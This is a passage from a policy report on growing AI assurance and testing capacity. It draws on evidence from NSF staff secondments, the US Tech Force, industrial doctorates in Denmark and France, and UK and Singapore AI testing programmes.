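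Another argument against favouritism is less convincing. Favouritism should help colleagues who already had NSF grants, and the paper reports no significant gain for them. But the estimated gain for this group was about $803,000, with a standard error of $568,000. The paper attributes the high estimate to a few scientists with enormous grants, but the result is still too imprecise to rule out a large gain.

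Together, the tests make crude favouritism unlikely, but they don't show that the secondments led to better science. The grants produced about as much research as other grants, and because NSF has a limited budget, much of the extra money would otherwise have gone to other applicants. NSF also funded the study and has an interest in a result that clears its reviewers.

Kolympiris and colleagues also conclude that lighter contact with an agency doesn't bring the same benefits as a secondment. Most rotators had already served NSF as outside reviewers, but the rotators' colleagues gained only after the full secondment. However, the sample contains only people who had won no grants in the years before the secondment, so it would exclude any colleague whom a part-time reviewer had helped to win one in those years. Cheaper arrangements, such as a seat on a public body's advisory panel, might therefore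 work better than Kolympiris and colleagues suggest.

### Early-career colleagues gained too, for about two years

A follow-up published in 2020, Hoenen and Kolympiris's *The value of insiders as mentors*, used new data on people in their first faculty job. The authors found 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments who had worked alongside a returned rotator. They compared them with three other groups:

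- 25 people who had joined a department with a rotator but hadn't overlapped with the rotator after the secondment
- 104 people who had studied under the same doctoral supervisors but joined departments without a rotator
- 60 people who had joined a related department at the same university

Each group addresses a different doubt. Students of the same supervisor, for example, have had similar training and tend to get jobs of similar standing, so a gap between them is less likely to reflect talent. The results were similar when the analysis left out the 55 people who had joined around or after the rotator's return, some of whom may have chosen the department because of it.

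New professors with a rotator as a colleague raised about $200,000 more than the first comparison group over the two years after the rotator's return, nearly half the value of an average first NSF grant. The difference was smaller when they were compared with students of the same supervisors. The researchers also scored how warmly each rotator's doctoral students had thanked them in their dissertations. Colleagues of the top-scoring tenth of rotators raised about $1.1 million over five years, against $684,000 for colleagues of the rest, which is some evidence that personal mentoring made the difference.

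The advantage faded after the second year. People who have just won a grant are busy with the research and may not apply again for a while. The rotator's knowledge may also go out of date. In their first full year with the rotator, new professors who were there when the rotator returned raised around $130,000, while those who arrived a year later raised about $70,000.

The advice seems to have been cautious as well. Having a rotator nearby made a new professor 82% more likely to win a grant of over $50,000 and 57% more likely to win one of over $250,000, but made no difference to the chance of winning one of over $1 million. Hoenen and Kolympiris call this a "go-safe" approach. They estimate that rotators, through their junior colleagues alone, influence where about $49 million of NSF money goes each year, or just over 1% of its research grants.

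### What does the host gain?

A rotator clearly does useful work for NSF, but it is much harder to find evidence on whether the permanent staff learn anything they retain after the rotator leaves.

NSF borrows academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities and certain non-profit bodies. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. Ordinary companies are not eligible, so a frontier developer can't lend staff to the US government this way. Congress originally intended the Act to strengthen state and local government, but according to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), federal agencies had mainly used the programme since 1975 to bring in people from universities. GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) counted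 3,996 assignments in the five years to 1988.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined how the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration managed the programme from 2016 to 2020. Auditors chose these four agencies because they seemed likely to use it often. Officials said the programme brought in leading scientists to run highly technical projects and was easier and cheaper than other ways of getting expertise. The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays what, taking into account how much of the person's time the agency wants and which side will benefit more. Yet all four agencies used the programme infrequently, and people on loan made up less than 1% of their civilian workforce in any year. HSToday reported that officials put this down to low awareness, salary limits and a reluctance to lose staff even for a while.

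These are officials' opinions about a scheme they chose to use, and the government has little data to check them against. GAO found that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, didn't have complete and accurate records, so it didn't know how often agencies used the programme. OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix this. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general had found in 2020 that the agency couldn't say how many of its employees were on assignment at any given time.

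In 2018 GAO recommended that NSF evaluate what its rotators contribute to its results, and by May 2021 NSF had not fully done so. We therefore have a dollar estimate of what universities gain from lending people to NSF, but no comparable figure for what NSF gains from borrowing them. This doesn't mean NSF gains less, since researchers can look up grant income in a public database, while better decisions by NSF's permanent staff would be much harder to measure.

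The UK's National Cyber Security Centre borrows company staff through its Industry 100 scheme. The secondees work there part-time, and their employers keep paying them. Because they split their week between the two organisations, they could bring what they learn back to the lender within days. The host could benefit just as quickly, for example by asking a secondee what a new kind of attack looks like from inside a bank. We can't infer much from the NSF studies about which side would gain more, because NSF rotators work full-time for the agency and mostly stop their university work.

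### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the largest recent attempt to bring technology workers into government for limited terms. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the government plans to recruit about 1,000 people a year in software, AI, cyber security, data and project management, for terms of one to two years. OPM advertises the jobs and assesses applicants. Individual agencies then choose, hire and pay the recruits, with no dedicated funding from Congress.

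About 30 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed up as partners at the start, and there were about 40 by May 2026. OPM says partners will provide training, nominate employees for temporary government service and help people who finish the programme find jobs in industry.

Most Tech Force participants are early-career recruits who become federal employees and have no employer to return to. Only the experienced managers who lead them are secondees in the usual sense. Partner companies release these managers on unpaid leave and may let them keep their company stock. Only three or four of them were in the process of joining in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

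The recruits were slow to arrive too, and the bottleneck turned out to be inside government. In January, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the big challenge would be the supply of people (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline*, 2026), although more than 35,000 had already expressed interest. By May, agencies had hired up to 200 people, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) puts the number at about 60 in June and about 500 on 17 November, half the goal for the first cohort. A Department of Energy official complained that the paperwork for new people took too long even after Tech Force had found them.

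The earlier Presidential Management Fellows programme had similar trouble. OPM also selected its finalists centrally and left agencies to hire them. LawAI reports that, on average, half the finalists in the ten years before the programme closed in 2025 never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring gave good candidates time to go elsewhere. Tech Force already has 500 people in post, a real achievement by comparison, but the government had pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers the year before.

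These recruits may also add little to public evaluation capacity. The project types LawAI found on the Tech Force website were AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. AI evaluation was not listed, though LawAI thinks it would fit. OPM planned to have some of its own recruits look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. These accounts include no recruit assigned to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, so it would be a mistake to count the 500 as AI testers.

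Permanent staff may not learn much from the recruits either. Many recruits will work in separate Tech Force teams, and only some will join existing units, according to Nextgov/FCW. The theory behind the NSF studies suggests that this arrangement is poor for the host, because tacit knowledge spreads through daily contact. Recruits are also not expected to stay. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on a bill in the House of Representatives that would make it easier to keep them. The government would then retain their skills, which no form of secondment achieves by itself.

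### What might a company learn from lending staff to an AI evaluator?

The NSF results suggest that public bodies that test AI take a risk when they borrow staff from a company, because the company may learn how they will test its models. The results concern research funding, so applying them to AI testing is an inference.

Suppose the regulator's X-ray team borrows an engineer from a company whose model it will later assess. After eighteen months she returns to the company with the same three kinds of knowledge that rotators took back to their universities. She knows that the team worries about portable scanners and distrusts results averaged over all patients, and she knows how late in the process it will still accept new evidence.

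Some of this would be good for patients, since the company might collect more images from portable scanners and fix a fault it had overlooked. But the engineer may also remember which archived scans the team uses. If her company tunes the model to those scans, the model could pass the test and still miss tumours in other hospitals. The NSF studies give some reason to worry that companies could get better at passing assessments without improving their models, because rotators' colleagues won more money with research of about the same quality as everyone else's.

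Both studies also count only money from the host, NSF, so they show that universities became better at dealing with NSF but not whether rotators brought home skills that were useful elsewhere. In AI assurance, it therefore matters a great deal who the lender is. A university that lends a lecturer to a testing team may get back someone who can train other testers, while an AI company that lends an employee may get back someone who knows how to satisfy testers.

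A returning secondee's knowledge might not stay useful for long. The benefits to new professors faded after two years, possibly because NSF's priorities had changed, and knowledge of an evaluator that replaces its tests every few months could become outdated much sooner. Shorter placements might also let less information out, since stays of under 16 months brought colleagues little or no measurable gain. But the evaluator's own staff would then have less time to learn from the secondee, which was a large part of the reason for borrowing one. Companies can also get the same knowledge by hiring people who have finished a term in government, and Tech Force's partners have agreed to help with that.

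If lenders learn as much as the NSF studies suggest, public bodies should consider lending staff as well as borrowing them. LawAI proposes that Tech Force send some existing government employees to partner companies for a year or two. A government tester working in a developer's evaluation team could see how the company builds its tests and which results it worries about, then explain this to colleagues who already trust her. The main danger is that the company offers her a better-paid job before she comes back. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act requires federal employees who go on assignment to agree to work for the government afterwards for as long as they were away. The Act doesn't cover loans to ordinary companies, but a similar rule for those loans would help.

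## What do co-funded university posts and research teams add?

In a co-funded post, a public funder and a company jointly pay for research that interests both the company and a university, so nobody has to leave a job to take part. The post can also last longer than a secondment, which ends after a year or two. The best evidence comes from company-based doctorates in Denmark and France, which seem to be good at supplying researchers to businesses but less good at supplying them to universities or public bodies. Neither programme was designed for AI assurance, and the British schemes designed for it have little track record yet.

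### Who employs the researcher?

Suppose the X-ray vendor wants a university to help find out why its model fails on portable scanners. It could part-fund a professor's chair, a fellowship or a doctoral student's project. It could also hire a professor for one day a week while she keeps her university job (a dual or joint appointment). Or it could join several universities in a research team that works on the problem for years.

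The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| Form | Who employs the person | Who sets the question | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly funded chair or fellowship | Usually the university | The academic, within a field agreed with the company | Usually the university, unless the contract gives the company rights |
| Company-based doctorate | The company, in Denmark and France | The company and the university, subject to public approval | The company and the university, as their contract divides it |
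| Sponsored doctoral place | Often nobody, as the student lives on a stipend | The student and supervisors, often with advice from the company | Whoever the sponsorship agreement names |
| Dual appointment | Both organisations | Each employer, in its own share of the week | Each employer may claim the work done in its time |
| Multi-year research team | Each partner employs its own staff | The company brings a problem and the partners plan the research | The partners, on terms they agree in advance |

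### An insurer and three universities

The clearest example in AI assurance is Assurance and Insurance for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), a £2 million partnership. The University of Edinburgh leads it, with the insurer AXA and the universities of Warwick and Oxford. AI2 is one of 23 new Prosperity Partnerships, which tackle problems that matter to industry, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *New partnership aims to develop insurance for AI risks*. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, pays part of the cost.

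The partners want to help insurers price the risk of an AI system failing, for example in a driverless car or a medical device. The University of Warwick's *New partnership to develop insurance for AI risks* (July 2025) describes a planned framework for auditing a system's accuracy, bias and privacy. Warwick's researchers will work on AI used in transport, manufacturing and energy, and study how better assurance might change insurance premiums. The budget would pay for about ten typical two-year KTPs. Neither announcement gives AXA's share of it.

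Insurers usually base premiums on past claims. A new X-ray model has no past claims, so the insurer must estimate how often the model will fail, how often a failure will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost. Good testing can supply the first estimate.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, work through a similar case, in which a model screens 50,000 mammograms a year for breast cancer. The calculation goes roughly like this:

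1. About 0.8% of the patients have cancer, so there are 400 cancers to find.
2. The model misses 131 of them, or about a third.
3. About 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, which makes 2.6 claims a year. The model also raises 7,682 false alarms, and 0.1% of these lead to a paid claim, adding another 7.7.
4. The policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. On average, the insurer can expect to pay out about $1.08 million a year.
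5. The insurer adds about 24%, partly to cover the cost of holding capital in case of a very bad year. The premium comes to about $1.34 million, or $27 per mammogram.

(The study gives the payouts and the premium as percentages of the loss in a very bad year, $22 million, and the dollar amounts follow from those.)

If the model missed 262 cancers, the insurer would face 5.2 claims for missed cancers instead of 2.6 and would have underpriced the policy. An insurer that can't check the miss rate may charge more to be safe or refuse to cover AI at all. In the United States, many are refusing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

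The insurer also needs to know which kinds of mistake the model makes, because overall accuracy can be misleading. The makers of a screening model have to choose how suspicious a scan must look before the model flags it. In the mammography example, the most accurate setting flags about five scans out of 50,000 and catches only about 1% of the cancers. The model is still right more than 99% of the time because so few patients have cancer. The setting used in the calculation above flags about 16% of scans and finds two thirds of the cancers.

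Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that insurers make a safer setting a condition of cover. They estimate that this would leave some firms worse off, because the extra false alarms would cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. Their figures come from a mathematical model with assumed claim rates, so they illustrate the method but are not estimates of what a real policy would cost. Orfanoudaki works at Oxford, but the study first appeared four years before AI2.

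### Will AI2 improve testing?

Lukasz Szpruch, AI2's lead academic, thinks that without rigorous standards for auditing AI systems, third-party assurance is likely to become a box-ticking exercise in which firms compete on price. At a panel summarised in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026), he described what had gone wrong with cyber insurance. Many people had hoped that insurers would push companies to improve their security, but security was hard to measure, so insurers relied on superficial surveys, and customers often chose the insurer that asked the fewest questions.

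Another panellist, Sue Turner, pointed out that an insurer may unknowingly cover many companies that use the same AI system. If a hundred hospitals buy the same X-ray model, a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same year. A failure rate measured at one hospital doesn't capture this risk, so an insurer would also need to know who else uses the model.

By late 2026, the people behind AI2 had published ideas about how such insurance could work. *The New Frontier*, by Schneider and Szpruch, suggests policies that pay out when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and lower premiums for companies that can show they test and monitor their systems well. Szpruch and colleagues posted a paper on insuring AI in September 2025, according to the reference list of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). This was only two months after the partnership was announced, so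 they probably began much of that work earlier. In January 2026, Radio and Podcast's *Creating a new kind of assurance & insurance framework for AI-related risks* (2026) still introduced the project by its aims. Neither the article nor the podcast's description mentions a finished audit framework or a policy priced with one. techUK's notice for an October workshop, *AI insurance in practice* (2026), also describes the market as still immature.

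Insurers might have done some of this work without a subsidy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a generative AI extension to cyber insurance that AXA XL, part of the AXA group, introduced in October 2024. Armilla, which began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025, told Buckley's panel that it bases its decisions on detailed technical tests of each system. The case for public money is stronger if AI2 publishes methods that AXA's competitors, assurance firms and regulators can use.

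Szpruch had also worked in such partnerships before. He leads FAIR, a programme on responsible AI in finance, which the University of Oxford's *New Prosperity Partnership to drive responsible AI adoption across UK financial sector* describes as a partnership involving the bank HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute. As with KTPs, some of the money is going to people who already know how to work with companies. The announced partners don't include a regulator or a public testing body, so the government will have to learn from AI2's publications or hire its researchers.

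### Doctoral training in AI assurance

The University of York runs SAINTS, a doctoral centre for the safety of AI in autonomous systems. York's original proposal, according to the summary published by UKRI (2023), was to give students experience with safety regulators, companies and the people who use the companies' systems, and to include industry experts in the supervision teams. One partner is NATS, which provides air traffic control. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* describes NATS's interest in keeping increasingly autonomous systems safe.

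A SAINTS student receives a stipend and doesn't have to work for a company. The University of York's *Safe AI PhD* lists jobs in industry, regulation and the public sector among the careers it prepares students for. Early contact with regulators could make students more likely to take those public sector jobs, since they would know what the work involves and whom to ask about it.

It is too early to know how many of York's doctoral graduates will end up testing AI, or for whom. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* dates the first intake to the 2024/25 academic year, so students on a four-year course would finish in about 2028. York plans to keep in touch with its graduates, so it could easily publish these figures.

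King's College London and Imperial College London have a similar centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which concentrates on symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and logic). Its industrial partners sponsor some students and help deliver the training, according to the centre's *Training the next generation of experts*. They also advised on the course's design and offer internships, according to its *PhD programme*. This should make graduates more useful to companies, but it may also lead students to learn more about the problems companies want to solve than about the ones a regulator would worry about.

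### Where do people go after a company-based doctorate?

Denmark has subsidised doctorates inside companies since 1988, and ran an earlier version from 1971. A company employs the student, who splits the working week equally between the company and a university for three years. The government pays 30–50% of the salary.

*The Effect of the Industrial PhD Programme on Employment and Income* (Danish Agency for Science, Technology and Innovation, 2012) used national registers to follow about 700 industrial PhD graduates. It compared them with the same number of ordinary PhD graduates, matched on sex, research field and earlier work experience. Close to 80% of the industrial PhD graduates worked in the private sector, compared with just under 50% of the others.

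Some of that gap must reflect what the students already wanted, which the registers don't record. But the gap is large, and three years inside a company would give most people useful contacts.

Industrial graduates also earned about 6% more, at 636,158 kroner a year against 597,380. The advantage disappeared when the researchers compared people within the same sector, and in the private sector ordinary graduates earned slightly more. So industrial graduates seem to have earned more because businesses pay better than public employers, not because businesses valued their doctorates more.

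France's equivalent, Cifre, began in 1981. At the time of the study *Évaluation des effets du dispositif Cifre* (Guillouzouic and Malgouyres, 2020), employers received €14,000 a year towards a salary of at least €23,484. An independent expert assesses each project's scientific value, and the student can't already have worked for the employer for more than nine months. The nine-month limit stops companies from claiming a subsidy for a job that already exists.

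The researchers compared engineers who had done a Cifre doctorate with engineers who had done an ordinary one, using surveys taken three years after graduation. They allowed for differences in age, sex, subject, school results, family background and career plans.

| Outcome | Difference for Cifre graduates |
|---|---|
| Having a permanent job | +18.1 percentage points |
| Pay | +6% |
| Publishing in a peer-reviewed journal before finishing | −16.2 percentage points |
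| Qualifying to apply for university lectureships | −15.5 percentage points |

The result for permanent jobs is fairly solid. The increase is large, since only 41% of the ordinary graduates had a permanent job. The researchers tested what would happen if the differences they couldn't observe mattered as much as the ones they could. The estimated increase in permanent jobs stayed between 15 and 18 percentage points, while the pay advantage fell to under 2% and, on the most pessimistic assumption, became a loss.

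Differences in career plans don't seem to explain Cifre students' lower publication rate. When they finished, only 17% hoped to do public research, compared with 40% of other students. But when Guillouzouic and Malgouyres looked only at people who wanted to work in the private sector, the gap in publishing was slightly larger, at 18.6 points. The doctorate itself may therefore reduce publishing, perhaps because companies want to keep results confidential or because students have less time to write papers when they also have to be useful at work.

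If doctorates in AI assurance followed the same pattern, they would ease the staff shortage at assurance firms but do less to produce the shared test methods the field needs. This is an inference from other fields, since neither country's study covered AI assurance or tested graduates' skills.

Even host companies often lose their Cifre graduates. In a 2016 survey, 27% were still with their host a year after finishing. Céreq, a French public research centre on training and employment, nevertheless compares getting a Cifre place to a job search, and in some cases to a trial before hiring.

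The evidence on companies is similar to that for KTPs. French companies that took a Cifre student added more researchers than just the student, and the study concludes that hosting one is usually part of a wider expansion. *Analysis of the Industrial PhD Programme* (Kuhn, 2011), an earlier Danish evaluation, compared about 270 host companies with similar companies that had never taken part. The hosts applied for more patents, and their profits and staff numbers grew faster, but Kuhn found no robust effect on productivity.

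Public testing bodies would have struggled to use either programme. Cifre was open to local authorities and some other public organisations, but it excluded central government services and independent public authorities, which include many regulators. Danish public institutions could apply, but they had to pay the full cost unless that year's budget included money for them. Under both programmes, as under KTP, a company could get a subsidised researcher more easily than a government AI testing team could.

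### Does a joint post keep an expert at the university?

Universities worry about losing AI experts to companies altogether. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that 221 professors at North American universities accepted jobs in industry between 2004 and 2018. The yearly number fell from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), and 28 of those 33 had tenure. These counts end before the generative AI boom, so today's numbers could be very different.

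Professors' departures also affect students. One analysis in *Measurement in AI Policy* links a one-standard-deviation increase in a university's losses of tenured AI professors to about 13% fewer of its graduates founding AI companies four to six years later. Founding a company is not the same as testing AI, but the delay suggests that the students affected were those who would have studied under the departed professors. A university that loses its only expert on X-ray models might not notice a shortage of testers for several years.

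A joint post could prevent some of this. The professor still teaches and supervises students for most of the week, and she brings back knowledge of real systems. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) notes that many important problems need resources on a scale universities no longer have, so a professor without a company post may be unable to work on them. The university is better off keeping her part-time if she would otherwise have resigned.

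However, a joint post may be a first step out of the university. The same report, based on conversations with American universities, found that joint appointments were becoming more common and that professors were spending a growing share of their time at companies. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers were increasingly moving from universities into industry, where they published less than academics but received twice as many citations on average. A professor who spends one day a week at a company can see the attractions of industry for herself, and the company can assess whether to hire her full-time.

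Counting departures can't settle the question, because nobody knows what joint appointees would have done without the joint post. A better study would follow professors who were offered a joint post and compare them with similar professors who were not. Until someone does this, both accounts are plausible, and each is probably true of some people.

How much a joint post helps AI assurance also depends on what the professor's company contract lets her share. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* reports that even professors who kept a 20/80 split were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. Suppose the X-ray expert spends one day a week at the vendor and learns why its model makes mistakes on images from portable scanners. Even if she stays at the university for the rest of her career, she may be unable to tell the hospital, her students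 or the fifteen-person assurance firm. A public funder could support joint posts only if the contract lets the professor publish test methods and advise regulators. Some vendors would then share less with her, but the public could consult the expert it was paying for.

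## What have publicly funded AI testing programmes delivered?

The UK and Singapore have funded programmes specifically to improve AI testing, so their results apply directly. The programmes have produced several open tools and at least 30 case studies of tests on working AI applications, but apparently have not measured whether anyone became better at testing. The UK's largest programme is running late, and it is unclear how much of its money is still available.

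### Four projects on bias

Work on the Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, so its results are the easiest to judge. DSIT launched it with Innovate UK in 2023 to find better ways of detecting and reducing bias in AI systems. It attracted 75 submissions and had four winners, according to The Open University (2024), which led one of the winning teams. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the funding at over £465,000, or about £116,000 per team.

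Coefficient Systems, the only company to lead a team, worked with Bays Consulting on AI that screens job applications. For each of four jobs, the team used a language model to write eight nearly identical CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. It then asked other models to rank the eight CVs and repeated this 200 times per job. A model that ignored the names would put each CV first about 25 times. The team found racial and gender bias across nine models, but the direction of the bias depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources role and men for a software engineering role. A test that averaged the two jobs could have missed these biases. The team released its test as an open-source toolkit called Fairground and plans to develop it into a commercial service.

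King's College London studied a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model did worse for people with short medical histories, such as younger patients and emergency admissions. It also underused laboratory results and vital signs, and women were underrepresented in its training data because hospitals had been worse at identifying cardiac arrests in women. The team redesigned the model and linked it to a map of clinical guidelines, so it no longer relied only on patterns in past records. The new model's accuracy held steady for patients with short histories, and clinicians at a workshop agreed with it about 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but DSIT's account doesn't give the number of cases or how much agreement to expect by chance.

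The Open University used two measures of fairness to examine its system for alerting tutors to students who may need help. "Statistical parity difference" compares how often the system flags students from different groups, while "equal opportunity" measures whether it is equally good at spotting the students in each group who need help. The two can conflict if one group needs help more often. The team found gender and disability bias that varied from module to module. It also tried out a dashboard that shows students the predictions about them, and published a framework that other universities can use.

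The Alan Turing Institute's team tested FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative. The team found no significant difference in how it classified statements about richer and poorer parts of the world, but adding a strongly positive sentence or a large number could change the classification. Someone could use this weakness to mislead investors. The team also released a toolkit that helps developers record and share fairness information. DSIT concludes that all four projects detected some bias, which is hard to reconcile with the main FinBERT result.

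These are useful results for less than half a million pounds. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission also worked with the teams. The Commission joined partly to improve its understanding of bias in AI. It explored with the teams when a biased system might break equality law. This can be hard to judge because some technical fixes favour a disadvantaged group and might themselves be unlawful. The Information Commissioner's Office discussed who should be able to see students' sensitive data. A regulator can't host a KTP associate, so this contact with working systems is valuable.

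However, the only evidence of what the regulators learned is their own reflections. DSIT reports no test of the regulators' staff or the project teams before or after the challenge. Some of the teams were also experienced. The Open University was building on an award-winning system, and hospitals were already piloting the model that King's College London improved. As with KTPs, the winners may have had the skills before they received the grants.

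### Where has the £11 million gone?

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is more than 20 times larger but has delivered much less so far. The UK government announced the £11 million fund in September 2025 to support new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI. It said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026.

The round seems to have missed that date. In a notice for an event on 28 September 2026, techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of government AI policies, listed the fund as active in July but named no recipients.

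Almost the same amount has gone to a single organisation, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for the UK's measurement standards. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement there. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives the contract's value as £10.5 million over the four years to March 2030. DSIT awarded it without a competition, on the grounds that no other supplier had the technical ability.

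NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, describes it as a central pillar. Neither explicitly says that the centre's £10.5 million comes out of the fund's £11 million. If it does, about £500,000 is left for other recipients, roughly what the Fairness Innovation Challenge cost. If it doesn't, the fund still has most of its money but has announced no awards. The contract is worth £12.6 million with VAT, more than the whole fund, so at least some of the money may come from elsewhere. The government could clarify this by publishing a budget.

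### What the measurement centre is for

Suppose an assurance firm gives the X-ray model 100 scans that show tumours, and the model misses 10 of them. The measured miss rate is 10%, but with only 100 scans, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Another firm might test the same model and report 14%, and the hospital would wrongly think one of the firms had made a mistake.

Measurement science addresses this sort of problem by requiring testers to define exactly what they are measuring, estimate the uncertainty in the result and say where the result applies. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that buyers need to know how far a test's results apply in their own setting. A miss rate measured on one hospital's scanners may be a poor guide to the miss rate on another's, however many scans the firm used.

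The centre will develop test methods, help companies try out new assurance tools and share knowledge among people who do this work. It is still at an early stage. In September it asked assurance firms, AI users, regulators and others which testing problems it should tackle first, with answers due by 9 October. It planned its official launch for 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* advertised information on "future funding and support opportunities", so companies may still be waiting for grants.

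Funding a national laboratory has a clear advantage over funding projects in companies. NPL's scientists can build on each other's work for four years and advise any regulator or assurance firm, while a KTP associate often leaves the host business within a few years. But the centre's published performance targets are modest, and include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The centre could meet these targets without any assurance firm getting better at testing.

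### Building a profession

The roadmap also promised a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. DSIT convened it nine months later, in June 2026, and BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it. Its members include NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the national standards and accreditation bodies. techUK runs a separate group that advises the consortium on behalf of industry.

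BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assurers need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work internationally
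- recommendations on how the profession should grow

In September, techUK said work on the first three was under way. It planned to test an "emerging" skills framework against practitioners' experience, so at least a partial draft probably existed. On 30 November, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) still described the consortium as driving work on the profession and mentioned no finished product. The consortium has until June 2027 to complete its first year, so it isn't late by its own timetable. But it started so late that assurance firms will probably wait almost two years from the roadmap for a finished framework.

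The skills framework is probably the most important of the five for building capacity. Universities could design courses around it, and the government says it will use the framework to decide whether to invest in more training. The code of ethics covers testers' conduct, so a tester could follow it without knowing that portable scanners cause errors.

A professional certificate could test that kind of knowledge, but it is further from being introduced. techUK expects certification to begin with AI auditing, the most mature part of the market (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026).

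### How Singapore pairs testers with AI users

Singapore began with practical tests through the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched in February 2025. By late May the pilot had matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and the organisers had published the results. More than 100 people from nine countries and territories took part, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

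Each pair tested an application that the organisation was already using. They didn't test the underlying language model separately, because the same model can behave very differently depending on the instructions and documents a company gives it. A hospital chatbot built on an excellent model might still give patients the wrong opening hours if it looks them up in an old leaflet.

The AI Verify Foundation's account of a later event describes one such test, of a customer service chatbot that looked up documents before answering. The testers checked whether it made things up, revealed private data, produced undesirable content or could be tricked, and how it handled religion, race, politics and royalty. Their main lesson was that a company can't simply copy guardrails, the filters on what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, from one product to another. A filter written for one country might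 miss remarks that would cause serious offence in another.

At the same event, a panel discussed datasets, metrics and evaluators as possible sources of difficulty in AI testing. For a hospital chatbot, the dataset might be questions like those real patients ask, including confused or badly spelled ones. The metric would define a failure, for example by specifying whether a correct answer that leaves out a warning counts as one. The evaluator, a person or another AI system, would then have to apply that definition to thousands of answers.

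EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. That was in May 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so they may now be able to do more of this work. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure, and the answer depends on the hospital and its patients. The finding supports the idea that testing involves tacit skill, although it is the organisers' own conclusion and not the result of an experiment.

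The pilot led to several further projects. IMDA consulted on a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines that initially covered the risks of made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks by malicious users. The organisers also planned to build the lessons into the Foundation's open-source testing toolkit, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. In July 2025 they turned the pilot into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Its latest group had 13 pairs, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One pair tested an AI agent that helps companies hire staff.

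Singapore's pilot went from launch to published results in under four months, less than half the time the UK took to convene its consortium. It also let assurance firms practise on systems whose owners had agreed to testing, whereas British firms may struggle to get access to their clients' systems.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot mostly used existing skills, since its testers were already specialists when they joined. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists the intended outcomes as better testing norms, a viable assurance market and ideas for testing tools, but not training new testers. The experienced testers probably learned something from working on unfamiliar applications, and new companies have kept joining, which suggests that businesses find the tests useful. However, this doesn't show how much anyone's testing improved.

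### Governments testing AI together

Public bodies can also pool their testing skills without involving assurance firms. In July 2025 an international network of government AI institutes published its third joint testing exercise. The UK, Singapore and Japan led it, joined by Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They tested AI agents, which can plan a task and use tools to carry it out, for problems such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security risks.

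The aim was to develop better, shared ways to test agents. This should help public evaluation capacity directly, because the testers work for or with the institutes. It does less for the private market, since a small assurance firm gets the published methods but not the experience of using them alongside experts.

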